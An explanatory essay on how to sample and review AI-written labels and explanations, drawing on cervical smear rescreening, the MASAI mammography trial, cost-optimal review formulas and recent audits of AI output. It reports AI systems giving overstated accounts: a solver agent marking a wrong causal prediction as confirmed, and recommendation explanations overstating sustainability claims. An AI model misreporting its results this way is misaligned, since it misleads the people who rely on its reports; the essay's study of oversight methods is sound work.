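*Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020) reports that UK guidance in the 1990s recommended a 60-second look at every negative or inadequate slide rather than a full recheck of 10%. By 1999, all laboratories in Wales and 96% of those in England gave these slides a quick second look.

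Amaral, Santos and colleagues (2003), in *Revisão rápida de esfregaços cervicais como método de garantia interna de qualidade*, compared two ways of rechecking 2,750 cervical slides that a Brazilian university laboratory had read as negative. One senior cytotechnologist reviewed every slide for one minute, and another rechecked about a tenth of them in full. Two specialists then read all the slides separately, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. The specialists found 84 abnormal slides that the first reading had missed.

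| | One-minute look at every slide | Full recheck of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Slides reviewed | 2,750 | 261 |
| Slides flagged as abnormal | 98 | 9 |
| Flagged slides that the specialists confirmed | 62 | 6 |
| Share of the 84 missed abnormalities found | 74% | 7% |
| High-grade lesions found, out of 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Reading time | 46 hours | About 21 hours |
| Reading time per abnormality found | 44 minutes | About 3.5 hours |

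The times for the full recheck assume 4.8 minutes per slide. The quick look took about twice as long in total as the full recheck and found ten times as many errors.

A full recheck is normally better than a quick look at finding an abnormality on any one slide. In 2000, Arbyn and Schenck's *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing* pooled 14 studies of quick looks and compared them with seven sets of results from full rechecks. They calculated that a quick look at every slide would find 4.7 times as many abnormal slides as a full recheck of 10%. Since the full recheck covers only a tenth of the slides, it must find about 2.1 times as many abnormalities per slide as a quick look, and each one takes nearly five times as long.

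Quick looks cause more false alarms, which someone has to resolve. In the pooled studies, only about 9% of the slides that raised suspicion were abnormal. Those figures imply that checking 10,000 negative slides would take 167 hours of quick looks, plus about 16 hours of full readings for some 200 suspicious slides, and would find 18 errors, or about 10 hours per error. A full recheck of 1,000 slides would take 80 hours and find about 4 errors, or roughly 21 hours per error.

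A third method is to choose slides by the patient's risk. Manrique, Amaral and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of 100% rapid rescreening of negative cervical smears as a quality assurance measure*, tested all three methods on 2,887 negative slides with blinded reviewers. Quickly rescreening every slide found 42 errors, rechecking 289 random slides found 1, and rechecking 690 slides chosen on clinical grounds found 8. Reviewers found errors in 1.2% of the clinically chosen slides, slightly less than the 1.5% they found by quickly rescreening every slide.

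Amaral and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that suggests why clinical risk was a weak guide. High-risk patients have more disease, but readers did not seem to misread their slides more often. The same could be true of AI-generated labels for important features. Errors in these labels do more harm, which is a good reason to check the labels, but the errors are not necessarily more common.

### Rechecks that find nothing

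In Amaral and colleagues' study, the 10% recheck estimated the error rate well. It found errors in 6 of 261 slides, or 2.3%, the same rate as the quick look at all 2,750 slides. Both estimates were below the specialists' figure of 3.1% because the reviewers missed some abnormalities. The recheck's estimate was less certain because the sample was smaller, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 5%, but the recheck took less than half as long as the quick look.

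Careless rechecking makes the original screening look more accurate than it was. In a public comment to a US advisory committee, Gill (2012) cites a laboratory that rescreened 200,000 tests in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 cytotechnologists. If the tests were divided evenly among the staff, each person had about 3,000. At the 0.18% rate in Arbyn and Schenck's pooled studies, rechecking 3,000 tests should reveal five or six errors, with less than a 1% chance of finding none. Poor rechecking seems a more likely explanation than almost perfect work by half the staff.

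At least two Welsh laboratories guarded against this by mixing known abnormal slides into the slides for quick review, according to Castanon. A team checking AI-written labels could similarly mix in labels found to be wrong in earlier audits and count how many its reviewers catch.

Quick looks also tire people. Amaral and colleagues trained their reviewers for two months and limited them to 40 slides at the start of each day. Their paper cites a recommendation of no more than 50 per session. At 40 a day, one person would need 250 working days to review 10,000 items, even though the looks would take only 167 hours in total.

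Some laboratories take the quick look before the main reading. *Liquid-Based Screening Tests Results* describes a protocol in which a specialist classified each slide in under a minute, without the patient's clinical details, and nobody used the result until the routine reading was complete. Every slide therefore gets an independent judgment in a small fraction of the usual time. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* reports a version at McGill University Health Center, where staff spent 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 smears to measure how many abnormalities their colleagues missed. They skipped this step for smears from high-risk clinics, because a pathologist always reviewed those.

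For AI-written labels, the equivalent would be for a reviewer to spend a minute on the excerpts and write down a few words before seeing the label. The cervical studies are not evidence for skimming the AI's labels and approving the plausible ones, because their quick reviewers looked at the cells themselves rather than at a description of them.

Wales has since moved towards using risk to decide which slides people check. Castanon reports that software began ranking slides there in 2012, and that only about 20% of those it classed as negative needed a manual check. From 2018 the programme tested first for the virus that causes most cervical cancer, which sharply reduced the number of slides to read.

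### One reader or two in the MASAI trial

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that needed only one reader. The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations fell at each level (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

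| Risk score | Approximate share of examinations | Radiologists | AI's marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 70% | One | None |
| 8 or 9 | 20% | One | Available after a first look |
| 10 | 10% | Two | Available after a first look |

The system also flagged the riskiest 1%, with scores above about 9.8. Radiologists were instructed to call these women back for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read examinations alone.

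In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The table combines whole-trial results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found.

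| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI-supported reading cut the number of readings by 44%. If one woman in ten has two readers and the rest have one, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction. The actual averages were slightly higher, at 1.15 with AI support and 2.07 without, because the count included meetings about difficult cases.

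Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did so.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply that only about 11 fewer appeared later as interval cancers (about 82, against 93 in the other group). Two randomly assigned groups of nearly the same size should contain similar numbers of cancers, yet 420 were found in the AI group and about 355 in the other. Some of this difference may be chance, and some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced only after the follow-up, or never. Finding a cancer early can still save a life, but the rise in sensitivity doesn't mean that 76 women would otherwise have developed symptoms within two years.

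### A score in full view

MASAI used risk tiers without blinding. Radiologists saw the AI's risk score from the start, in their worklist and beside the image. They first read each examination without the AI's marks, then looked again with any marks shown. When an examination had two readers, the second could see the first one's assessment, which is normal practice in that region.

A radiologist who opened an examination with a score of 2 therefore knew that the AI had rated it low-risk and that nobody else would read it. Incorrect AI advice influenced radiologists in the mammography experiments, so a missed cancer would be most likely to stay missed in these examinations. The trial's good results show that the procedure as a whole worked, but they can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks, or show how one radiologist would have done without either.

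The MASAI trial could do this partly because cancers that screening misses tend to appear later, and the researchers could count them. A wrong label for a neuron may never cause a visible problem, so a team that copied MASAI's tiers would still need some random independent-first reviews in its low-risk tier.

The score was also worse at ranking interval cancers, which matter most here. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the riskiest tenth contained 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but only 45% of interval cancers. Suppose AI-first reviewers overlook 250 errors in 10,000 labels. A random tenth of the labels would contain about 25 of those errors. If a score worked as well on overlooked labels as Transpara did on interval cancers, the riskiest tenth would contain about 113. Independent-first review of either set of 1,000 labels would take 333 hours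 at 20 minutes per label. Reviewing the riskiest tenth would catch far more errors, but about 137 would remain among the other 9,000 labels, and the team would have no way to count them.

### AI as an independent reader

An AI can also save work without showing its answer to anyone. In some programmes two radiologists already read independently, and an AI could replace one of them. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes one such programme, in which neither reader saw the other's decision and the most experienced radiologist settled disagreements.

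Karin Dembrower and colleagues tested this in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists and an AI read every examination, and the radiologists did not see the AI's result. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a high AI score sent an examination to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had noticed anything. Because the three readings were separate, the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on the same women. One radiologist with AI performed about as well as two radiologists and produced fewer false positives, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site.

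Replacing one of two readers with AI halves the number of first readings, so this design saves about as much reading as MASAI's tiers. Hiding the AI's answer adds reading time when people review labels, but not here, because each mammogram needs a full human reading anyway.

The extra cost in breast screening is more likely to come from adjudicating disagreements. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found that second readers agreed with a radiologist's first reading 93% of the time and with an AI's first reading 80% of the time. Much of the gap came from the AI's false alarms.

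In that experiment, four radiologists served as second readers and could see the first reader's marks on the images, so their reviews were not independent. They reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was an AI for about half of the cases and a radiologist for the rest. Final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time after an AI's reading and 85.0% after a radiologist's. The AI's first readings were wrong more often, but the odds that the second reader corrected a wrong reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI.

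This extra scepticism mostly removed false alarms, such as harmless calcium deposits, which are easy to recognise once a box surrounds them. Across all the readings, the second reader dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed. Telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a person raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. A review tool can disclose this at no cost, but doing so is a much weaker safeguard than hiding the marks.

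### The best split between cheap and expensive reviews

American workload rules already account for tiered review. Some laboratories use software that picks out the parts of a slide most worth examining. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reported in 2010 that examining only those parts counted as half a slide, while examining them and then reading the full slide counted as one and a half. The average count per slide is therefore 0.5 plus the share of slides that go on to a full reading. If that share is 20%, each slide counts as 0.7 on average, and a limit of 100 allows about 142 slides a day. If more than half need a full reading, reading every slide in full from the start uses less of the daily limit.

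A team that wants to estimate an error rate can calculate the best split more exactly. Suppose it gives n₁ randomly chosen explanations a cheap review costing c₁ minutes each, and gives n₂ of those, again chosen at random, an independent-first review costing c₂. It starts from the share that the cheap reviews call wrong, then corrects it using the explanations with both verdicts. If r is the correlation between the two verdicts and V is the variance of the independent-first verdicts, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

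V × ((1 − r²)/n₂ + r²/n₁)

The cheap reviews can predict a share r² of the variation in the expensive verdicts, and the team averages that part over the larger sample. The team can estimate the rest only from the smaller sample.

One more independent-first review lowers the variance by about V(1 − r²)/n₂², and one more cheap review lowers it by about Vr²/n₁². The split is best when both give the same reduction per minute:

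(1 − r²)/(c₂n₂²) = r²/(c₁n₁²)

Rearranging gives the best ratio:

n₂/n₁ = √(((1 − r²)/r²) × (c₁/c₂))

The same result follows from recent work on evaluating AI output. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, combine a cheap rater, such as an AI model, with an expensive one, such as a human expert. They prove that the best random rate for the expensive rater is

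√((c₁/c₂) × E/(V − E))

where E is the average squared difference between the two ratings. If the team first rescales the cheap ratings to predict the expensive ones as well as a straight line can, E equals (1 − r²)V and the two formulas are identical.

The next table divides 100 hours of review time across a batch with a 5% error rate. An AI-first review takes 2 minutes, an independent-first review takes 20 minutes, and an automated score uses a thousandth as much of that time as an independent-first review.

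| Cheap tier | Correlation r | Cheap reviews | Independent-first reviews | Best ratio | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 300 | | 1.26 |
| AI-first review | 0.5 | 463 | 254 | 55% | 1.29 |
| AI-first review | 0.7 | 710 | 229 | 32% | 1.18 |
| AI-first review | 0.9 | 1,185 | 181 | 15% | 0.91 |
| Automated score | 0.7 | 9,020 | 291 | 3% | 0.93 |

At a correlation of 0.5 the cheap tier is not worth having. The formula still gives a ratio, because it assumes that the team will pay for cheap reviews, but the variance is about 5% higher than if the team spent all 100 hours on independent-first review. The cheap tier helps only if

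r > 2√(c₁c₂)/(c₁ + c₂)

which is 0.57 for reviews of 2 and 20 minutes.

The best ratio in the table falls from 55% to 3%, while the number of independent-first reviews stays between 181 and 300. With an automated score, a ratio of 3% still means 291 of these reviews, because the set of scored labels is much larger. A fixed fraction such as the American 10% is therefore a poor guide to how much independent checking a batch needs.

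### How good the cheap verdict has to be

A correlation of 0.7 is hard to reach when errors are rare. The table below gives the correlation for AI-first reviewers of different quality, assuming that 5% of labels are wrong and independent-first verdicts are always right. The last column compares the total reviewing time with that of independent-first review alone, at the same precision.

| Wrong labels that AI-first reviewers reject | Correct labels that they reject | Correlation r | Time for the same precision |
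|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.89 | 54% |
| 80% | 2% | 0.72 | 85% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.70 | 88% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.51 | 104% |
| 20% | 0% | 0.44 | 108% |

Reviewers who catch half of the errors are useful if they never reject a correct label. If they reject 2% of correct labels, the benefit disappears, because correct labels are so common that nearly half of the rejections are false alarms. Even the better cases hardly justify running a second review process, since the saving is 12% at a correlation of 0.7.

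This depends heavily on the team's aim, since a quick tier can be excellent for finding errors even when it adds little to an estimate. In Amaral and colleagues' data on cervical slides, the correlation between verdicts from one-minute looks and the specialists' diagnoses was 0.67. If a specialist diagnosis took two readings of 4.8 minutes, adding the quick looks would reduce the time needed to estimate the miss rate by only about 8%. Yet the quick looks found ten times as many missed abnormalities as the 10% recheck.

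Automated scores take so little time that a much weaker correlation is enough to make them worthwhile. If a score takes a thousandth of the time of an independent-first review, it saves time overall when its correlation is above about 0.06, and at 0.3 it saves about 7% of the total time. A correlation of 0.7 is probably too optimistic for neuron labels. Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores came close to 0.7, but that correlation was with graded ratings from people who had seen the labels, not with independent verdicts of right or wrong.

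Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a rule for cases where the cheap rater is more reliable on some items than on others. An item's chance of getting an expensive rating should be proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on it, up to a threshold above which every item gets one. Below that threshold, an item with four times the expected squared error is twice as likely to get an expensive rating. In their simulations, the method helped most when some items were much harder than others, and gave no benefit when the cheap rater's errors were large compared with the variation in the expensive ratings.

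Both rules depend on quantities that the team doesn't know at the start. At a 5% error rate, a pilot of 100 independent-first reviews would contain only about 5 wrong labels, too few to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7. A wrong guess about these quantities wastes some time but does not bias the result much, because the random independent-first reviews correct the verdicts from the quicker reviews, however accurate those are. The correction works only if different people do the two kinds of review on any given item, as Manrique and colleagues arranged for their slides. A reviewer who has already approved an AI's label can no longer judge the evidence without it.

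## What recent AI research proposes and what it does

US laboratories recheck a fixed 10% of negative smear tests. Barez and colleagues recently recommended a similar starting point for AI-written explanations, with human experts reviewing a fixed share chosen at random, for example 5%. In three other 2026 papers, researchers reviewed between 59 and 400 items of AI output per paper.

### Hiding the reason for selection

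The proposal is the first of five layers of guardrails for automated interpretability, the use of AI to analyse neural networks. Auditors draw the random sample to cover different levels of difficulty, types of feature and mechanisms. The experts may also receive explanations that an automated check flagged or that another method has already verified, and they should not know which are which.

The Broiler Chicken order mixes documents in the same way, so that the expert reads them all with equal care. But the guardrails do not require the expert to write a hypothesis before reading the AI's explanation, so they permit AI-first review, which risks anchoring the expert. Barez and colleagues list automation bias among the dangers of automated interpretability, but their concern there is that researchers will trust results that only look rigorous.

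A team could add a sealed hypothesis without changing the rest of the layer. For a sample of 500 labels, this would raise review time from about 17 hours (2 minutes per label) to about 63 hours (7.5 minutes per label).

The other four layers rely less on human readers:

- **Consistency and causality.** The pipeline writes an explanation several times, using different settings or AI models, and sends inconsistent ones for review. It also tests some explanations by intervening on the network.
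- **Adversarial tests.** Auditors build features designed to fool the pipeline and see whether it produces the misleading explanation.
- **Error estimates.** The pipeline reports its confidence and its estimated error rate, and auditors test it on features that people have already explained.
- **Rules for regulators.** Regulators treat unchecked explanations as weak evidence, and repeat the analysis when the pipeline or the network changes.

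A consistency check can miss an error that every version makes, for example because all the models saw only the strongest activations.

Barez and colleagues also suggest that human investigators concentrate on features whose descriptions are relevant to safety. This saves time, but a dangerous feature wrongly described as something harmless would not reach them. A 5% random sample would give such a feature only a one in twenty chance of review.

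### A fixed 5% at different batch sizes

Barez and colleagues offer 5% as an example and do not derive it. The table shows what a 5% sample achieves if the experts would recognise any wrong explanation in it but find none. The last column gives how many explanations they would have to review without finding an error to rule out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence.

| Explanations in the batch | 5% sample | Hours at 20 minutes each | Highest plausible error rate | Reviews needed to rule out 1% |
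|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 3 | 26% | 155 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 167 | 0.6% | 294 |
| 1.5 million | 75,000 | 25,000 | 0.004% | 299 |

Reviewing 5% of the smallest batch is far too little. If ten reviews find no errors, about 50 of the 200 explanations could still be wrong. Spreading the ten across five types of feature, as the guardrails recommend, leaves two per type, which is enough to learn almost nothing about any one type.

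Reviewing 5% of the largest batch is probably far too much. One person would need more than 15 years to review those 75,000 explanations, and at $60 an hour the work would cost $1.5 million, compared with EleutherAI's estimate of $1,300 for writing the labels. About 100 hours of review would be enough to rule out a 1% error rate.

A sample of 75,000 might make sense for a team that needed a separate 1% limit for each of 250 feature types, since each limit requires about 300 reviews. It would still be a poor way to correct errors, because it would miss about 95% of them.

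If AI-first reviewers catch only half of the errors, a clean sample of 500 rules out only rates above about 1.2%, instead of 0.6%.

### Audits of human understanding

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) apply sampling to the people who direct an AI's work. They are concerned that AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies and that people approve more of it than they can follow. In a study of open-source AI projects, they found that the median regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code in spring 2026 as in early 2024. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for code with traces of AI use and by 54% for other code.

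In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor selects a research contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a company trains its models. The auditor studies the contribution before telling the people responsible, then questions them at short notice in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The people being questioned may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. At least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect, but they don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if no one in the field knows.

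The auditor grades the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit's permission to release anything can be suspended.

A comprehension audit resembles independent-first review in that people have to show what they know without seeing an AI's answer. The auditor also tries to find out what they understood when they approved the work, so that last-minute study doesn't count. But a team can understand its work thoroughly and still be wrong, so the audit does not replace a check of the work itself.

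Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits it takes to find at least one failure. The numbers follow from the detection formula in the first section.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

They describe 17 audits per quarter as a modest budget that would reliably reveal a widespread loss of understanding. The audits would be less reliable at detecting a smaller problem. If 5% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure, and four quarters of audits have a 97% chance. If all 17 teams pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%.

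For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to use warning signs as well as random selection. Auditors could choose some contributions because they are important, new, or show little evidence of human review, and select the rest at random. Suppose that 5% of all contributions would fail an audit, but 15% of those with warning signs would. If auditors checked 12 contributions with warning signs and 5 random ones in a quarter, they would have an 89% chance of finding at least one failure.

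The drawback is a much weaker estimate of the overall failure rate, which has to come from the random audits. Five random audits that find no failures are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. To protect this small sample, the proposal requires auditors to complete every randomly selected audit, although they may drop a contribution they chose themselves if a first look suggests that the team understands it. They must also report the two kinds of audit separately.

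The table's probabilities are correct only if failures are independent, and they may not be within a research group. Suppose the 17 audits cover only four teams, and each team either understands all its work or none of it. If a quarter of teams understand none of their work, the chance of finding a failure is about 68%, not 99%. Auditors can avoid most of this reduction by sampling contributions from the whole organisation.

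No company has tried these audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the grading rules to need refinement. They suggest a pilot in which the company would respond to the findings but would not have to stop any work.

### How three research teams checked AI output

The audits researchers have carried out are simpler. The examples below differ in how the researchers drew their samples and what they hid from the reviewers, but they are not a survey of the field.

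Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, studied decisions that follow rules, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit. They used AI to edit one piece of evidence in a case, then label whether the edited case still meets a particular condition and what the final decision should be. The labels are shorter than explanations, but they are similar claims about why an outcome changes.

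The researchers drew 400 of their 6,913 pairs of original and edited cases uniformly at random. Three reviewers judged each pair separately and then discussed their disagreements. They could see the rules and both versions of the case, but not the label for the edited case, the AI's judgments or one another's answers. They also judged the condition before learning what kind of edit the AI had intended to make. This audit is the closest of the three to independent-first review.

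The reviewers found 37 wrong condition labels but 15 wrong decisions, because a wrong label does not always change the decision. For example, if an applicant needs both residence and a job, a mistake about residence does not affect the decision when the applicant has no job. The error rate was 9.3% if the standard covered the reasoning and 3.8% if it covered only the outcome.

Zhang and colleagues corrected the errors they identified and caution that these rates do not describe the corrected data. If they had corrected only the pairs in the sample, about 600 wrong condition labels would have remained among the other 6,513 pairs.

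The researchers also separately reviewed 400 pairs to find errors. They covered each of 349 groups of related cases and added pairs from types of edit that were prone to error or that the sample had barely covered. They state that this review does not give an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) had an AI model explain why it was recommending a hotel or a brand of instant coffee. A second AI model judged that 99.2% of the 790 explanations meant to mention sustainability made only claims that the product information supported. The other six overstated that information, for instance by turning "recyclable packaging" into a promise that the packaging would be recycled.

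Two researchers then checked part of this work by hand, classifying the persuasive technique in 79 explanations and judging the factual support for 59. They did not know which technique the AI had been told to use or the second model's verdicts. This blinding kept those verdicts from influencing them, but the first model's wording still could, because they had to read the explanations to judge them.

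On factual support, one researcher agreed with the AI judge on all 59 explanations and the other on 58. This is good evidence that the judge was usually right, but 59 explanations is a small sample for measuring an error rate below 1%. If the judge had wrongly approved 16 of the 790 explanations, or 2%, a random sample of 59 would have had about a 29% chance of including none of them.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that adjusts the settings of a solver, a program that finds the best solution to problems such as production planning. The agent predicts what each change will do, then reads the solver's log and writes a verdict with an explanation. Experts compared 60 of 2,505 verdicts with the logs. They judged that the evidence supported 45 explanations and contradicted nine. In the other six, the agent claimed more about the cause than the evidence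 could show.

In one contradicted explanation, the agent was right that the solver had become faster but wrong about why. It had predicted that each step of the solver's search would take less time, and it marked the prediction as confirmed when the solver finished sooner. But the time per step had more than doubled, and the solver finished sooner because it took fewer steps. A reviewer who checked only whether the change had helped would have approved this explanation.

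The experts had the agent's verdict and explanation to compare with the logs, and Luo and colleagues describe no step in which the experts first formed their own view. Some experts may therefore have accepted plausible explanations too easily. If so, the true share of bad explanations would be higher than reported.

The sample also needs weighting to represent all 2,505 verdicts. Luo and colleagues took ten verdicts from each of six datasets, using a fixed pseudo-random order that did not depend on how well the agent had performed. The largest dataset has 752 verdicts and the smallest 319, so each reviewed verdict represents about 75 verdicts in the largest and 32 in the smallest. They present the 45 out of 60 only as a description of the sample.

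The next table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals. Those for the recommendation and solver audits are rougher because they assume simple random sampling. The recommendation rows count disagreements between the AI judge and whichever researcher disagreed with it more often.

| What the reviewers checked | Reviews | Errors or disagreements | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition labels in rule-based decisions | 400 | 37 (9.3%) | 7% to 12% |
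| Final decisions in the same cases | 400 | 15 (3.8%) | 2% to 6% |
| Persuasive technique in recommendations | 79 | 3 (3.8%) | 1% to 11% |
| Factual support in recommendations | 59 | 1 (1.7%) | 0.3% to 9% |
| Solver explanations, contradicted or overstated | 60 | 15 (25%) | 16% to 37% |

None of these samples could show that an error rate was below 1%. Sixty reviews were plenty to show that the solver agent's explanations needed checking, but would be a weak basis for relying on them, because even 60 reviews that found no errors would leave an error rate of nearly 5% plausible.

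Across the three audits, a 5% rule would have required reviews of 346 rule-based cases, slightly fewer than the researchers reviewed, and 125 solver verdicts, about twice as many as they reviewed. It would have required reviews of only 40 of the 790 recommendations, although errors were rarest in that batch and so required the largest sample to measure.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

These intervals are also reliable only if the reviewers were right. A fourth paper, *From Residuals to Reasons* (Rezaei and Krishnan, 2026), tested its reviewers with explanations that the researchers knew to be faulty. In this paper, AI agents study a statistical model's mistakes, write formulas to correct them, and give a reason for each formula. In one formula, for a model that predicts protein yield, two ingredients work better together. When the researchers shuffled the ingredients' names, the agents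 wrote equally fluent reasons for the wrong ingredients.

Two raters without specialist training, who did not know which items came from shuffled data, flagged 80 of 100 such corrections. Three AI judges flagged between 55 and 69. The earlier figure of 373 reviews to detect a 1% error rate was based on the same 80% catch rate. At the AI judges' catch rates, detection would take between 433 and 544 reviews.

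Reviewers would probably catch fewer labels that are nearly right than labels with shuffled names, because shuffling produces crude errors. A team that plants wrong labels to test its reviewers should therefore include some that are slightly too broad or too narrow.

### Errors with a common cause

An AI system can repeat the same mistake throughout a batch, as Barez and colleagues warn, but such a mistake is fairly easy to find if it is common. Suppose an AI system mislabels every feature that responds mainly to text in languages other than English, and that there are 500 of these among 10,000 features. A random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 will include about 15. A mistake that affects only 20 labels is much easier to miss, because a random sample of 300 has a 46% chance of including at least one of them.

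A team that finds 15 scattered errors can correct only those 15, but if the errors have a common cause, the team can look for the rest. Software could list every feature whose activating excerpts are mostly in other languages, and reviewers could check all 500 labels in about 63 hours. The team could also rewrite the 500 labels with a better prompt and then review a random 100 of them. That review would take about 12.5 hours and, if all 100 labels were correct, would rule out an error rate above 3%.

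Zhang and colleagues followed a similar principle. When they found in their targeted review that a piece of evidence did not belong to the condition it was supposed to support, they removed the other edits of that evidence too.

The team should define the affected class by its cause, such as the language of the excerpts, and not by which labels turned out to be wrong. Otherwise it could explain away every error in the sample and declare the rest of the batch sound. If the team defines the class by its cause, the about 285 reviews outside the class are still a random sample of the other 9,500 labels.

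Common causes also make an estimated error rate less precise when a team reviews items in groups instead of drawing each one at random, for example because a reviewer who has read one case can quickly check several edits of it. If the first edit has a wrong label, the others may well have the same fault, so each extra review adds less information. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

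design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items reviewed per group, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results within a group are. ρ is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if each group is entirely right or wrong. Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the number of independent reviews that would provide about as much information.

Zhang and colleagues built 6,913 pairs from 1,041 starting points, each consisting of a case and one piece of evidence to edit, or about 6.6 pairs per starting point. Suppose they had chosen 60 starting points at random and reviewed all of the roughly 400 pairs built from them. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 5.6 × 0.5 = 3.8, and the 400 reviews would give the same precision as about 105 independent ones. The margin of error around 9.3% would grow from about 3 percentage points to 5.5. If ρ were 1, the 400 reviews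 would give the same precision as 60 independent ones, one for each starting point.

Grouping can still save time. Suppose a reviewer needs 10 minutes to read a case and 2 minutes to judge each edit, so the 60 groups take about 23 hours. With ρ at 0.5, a random sample of 105 pairs would give the same precision in about 20 hours, so grouping is slightly slower. With ρ at 0.2, a random sample would need about 188 pairs and 35 hours to match the groups' precision. A team that is unsure of ρ can review a few groups first to see whether the errors cluster.

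The same reasoning applies when a team wants to predict how well a different AI system will perform. If most errors come from weaknesses specific to one system, 300 reviews of its labels are closer to one observation than to 300.
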